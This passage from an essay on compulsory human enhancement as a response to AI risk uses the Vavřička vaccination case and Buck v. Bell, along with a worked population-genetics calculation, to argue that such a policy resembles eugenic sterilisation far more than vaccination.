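Alexy's formula rightly counts weak evidence against a policy, but its verdict depends on his scales. His scale for importance stops at 4, so saving four million lives in expectation counts no more than any other serious benefit. If it counted as 1,000 instead, the result would be 4 / (1,000 × ¼), or 0.016, and the women would lose. Similarly, his lowest score for evidence only divides by four, whereas the sceptical adjustment cut an estimate of 50 basis points to 0.12, dividing it by roughly 400. Using 1/400 for reliability and 1,000 for importance gives 1.6,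 and the women would win again.

### A vaccination duty with small individual effects

In *Vavřička and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a policy in which each person's contribution is tiny. Czech law requires parents to have their children vaccinated against nine diseases. Pavel Vavřička refused some of the vaccines for his two children and had to pay a fine and costs of about €110. Preschools had turned away the other five applicants because they were unvaccinated. The court found by sixteen votes to one that the Czech Republic had not violated the applicants' rights (Nilsson, 2021, *Mandatory Vaccination in the Czech Republic does not Violate Human Rights*).

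Doctors vaccinate about 100,000 Czech children a year, so one refusal lowers coverage among them by about a thousandth of a percentage point. The court asked whether the policy as a whole was justified, not whether vaccinating any particular child would prevent an outbreak. High coverage protects children who cannot have the vaccines for medical reasons, and the court thought a state could require others to accept a remote risk for their sake, out of social solidarity. The Czech government put that risk at five or six cases of serious, potentially lifelong injury for every 100,000 children.

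The court was also lenient about necessity. The applicants had suggested less intrusive ways to protect public health, but the court held that the "notional availability" of these alternatives did not change its conclusion. It asked only whether the Czech authorities had stayed within the wide discretion it allows states in health policy.

An advocate of compulsory enhancement could cite this judgment, because the court accepted a duty whose benefit appears only when many people comply, and it didn't make the state prove that a voluntary policy would fail. But the court's reasons depended on the features of this particular policy. European states broadly agreed that childhood vaccination works, and most vaccinated children benefit from it themselves. A child with a medical reason was exempt, and an exemption on grounds of conscience was possible. Nobody could vaccinate a child by force. Toebes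 (2022), in *Introductory Note to Vavřička v. Czech (Eur. Ct. H.R.)*, notes that the court considered the penalties moderate, and that because it relied on the best interests of children, the judgment does not directly settle the case for other compulsory vaccines.

The court examined the policy less closely because it did not involve force. It normally gives states less discretion when they interfere with someone's most intimate rights, as compulsory medical treatment can, but it gave this consideration less weight because Czech law allowed only indirect penalties. The same reasoning could not apply to a law that forced women through IVF and pregnancy.

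### From vaccination to sterilisation

In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the United States Supreme Court had already stretched an argument about vaccination much further. It upheld a Virginia law that allowed the state to sterilise people in its institutions if officials found that they had a hereditary form of "insanity or imbecility" (Encyclopedia Virginia, *Buck v. Bell* (1927)). The state considered Carrie Buck, her mother and her daughter feeble-minded, and wanted to sterilise Carrie. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes cited a 1905 decision that had upheld compulsory smallpox vaccination and wrote that its principle was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes".

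Buck's side also objected that the law treated people unequally because it covered only those in institutions. Holmes replied in *Buck v. Bell* that a law does all that is needed "when it does all that it can" (Karst, 1986). Although he was addressing unequal treatment, his reply also shows how little the size of the benefit mattered to him. American states sterilised almost 70,000 people, about 20,000 of them in California (Teaching American History, *Buck v. Bell*, 1927).

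Simple genetics shows that such a programme could achieve little, even if one recessive gene had caused the condition. A child has a recessive condition only if both parents pass on the harmful version of the gene. Let *q* be the share of all copies of the gene that are harmful. If people choose partners without regard to the gene, *q*² of children have the condition, and 2*q*(1 − *q*) are healthy carriers with one harmful copy.

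Now suppose the state prevents every affected person from having children. Only carriers can then pass on the harmful version, and half the copies they pass on are harmful. Its share in the next generation is

*q*(1 − *q*) / [(1 − *q*)² + 2*q*(1 − *q*)] = *q* / (1 + *q*).

Turning this upside down gives 1/*q* + 1, so 1/*q* rises by exactly one in each generation. After *n* generations,

1/*q*ₙ = 1/*q*₀ + *n*.

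If 1 child in 100 is affected, *q* is 1/10 and 1/*q* is 10. If 1 in 10,000 is affected, *q* is 1/100 and 1/*q* is 100. Getting from the first rate to the second therefore takes 90 generations, or about 2,250 years if a generation lasts 25 years.

Progress is slow because most of the harmful copies are in people who seem healthy. When 1 child in 100 is affected, 18 in 100 are carriers, and carriers have 90% of the harmful copies. When 1 in 10,000 is affected, carriers have 99% of them. Sterilising every affected person for a whole generation would then lower the rate of affected births only from 100 per million to about 98 per million. The formula also holds only if the state finds everyone with the condition. If it found only a tenth of them, getting from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 would take more than 900 generations.

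The formula does not apply to every kind of genetic selection. Traits that depend on many genes, such as intelligence, can change much faster, so choosing among embryos can produce a predicted gain in a single generation. But "feeble-mindedness" was not a single recessive trait either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on eugenics explains that eugenicists often treated poverty and other social circumstances as inherited defects.

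The sterilisation policy continued after it became clear that hidden recessive genes made it nearly useless for changing the population. Some eugenicists began to defend it as a way to spare society the burden of caring for the children of the people it targeted, according to *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*. Compulsory enhancement could also outlive its purpose. If new evidence showed that AGI would arrive before the children grew up, officials who already had the power to control reproduction could find other reasons to keep that power, such as economic growth or military strength.

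### Where enhancement against AI risk belongs

Holmes was right that a state may sometimes impose a burden on one person to protect others, but he wrongly treated this as settling how large the burden could be and how good the evidence had to be.

| | Czech vaccination duty | Virginia sterilisation | Compulsory enhancement against AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to people who refuse | A single fine of up to about €400, or no preschool place | Officials could sterilise them anyway | Forced IVF and pregnancy, or punishment |
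| Benefit to the person treated | Usually protection from disease | None | None for the woman, perhaps some for the child |
| Main burden | A few injections, with about half a basis point of risk of serious injury | Permanent loss of fertility | Invasive treatment, pregnancy and a child she did not choose to have |
| Evidence that the policy works | Long experience and broad agreement | Very poor | No direct evidence, and doubt about whether it raises or lowers the risk |

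Voluntary enhancement doesn't belong in this table, because a woman who is free to refuse it doesn't need protection from the state's reasons for offering it. Compulsory enhancement is much closer to sterilisation than to vaccination. The AI catastrophe it is meant to prevent would be far worse than anything Virginia was trying to prevent, but the severity of a danger is not evidence that a particular policy would reduce it. Health officials can also measure the effects of vaccination within a few years, and change or end the programme if it fails. Nobody would know for decades whether enhanced children had lowered the risk from AI, and by then most of the women would have borne the whole burden.

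A milder policy would be harder to classify. Suppose enhancement were as safe as vaccination and clearly benefited children, there were good evidence that it lowered AI risk, and too few families were choosing it. A single €400 fine for parents who already had embryos in a clinic and declined to enhance them would then resemble the Czech law in most respects, although it would still penalise a choice about what kind of child to have. None of those conditions holds in 2026. An ordinary tax could also raise far more money for alignment research without the government having to ask anyone about their embryos.
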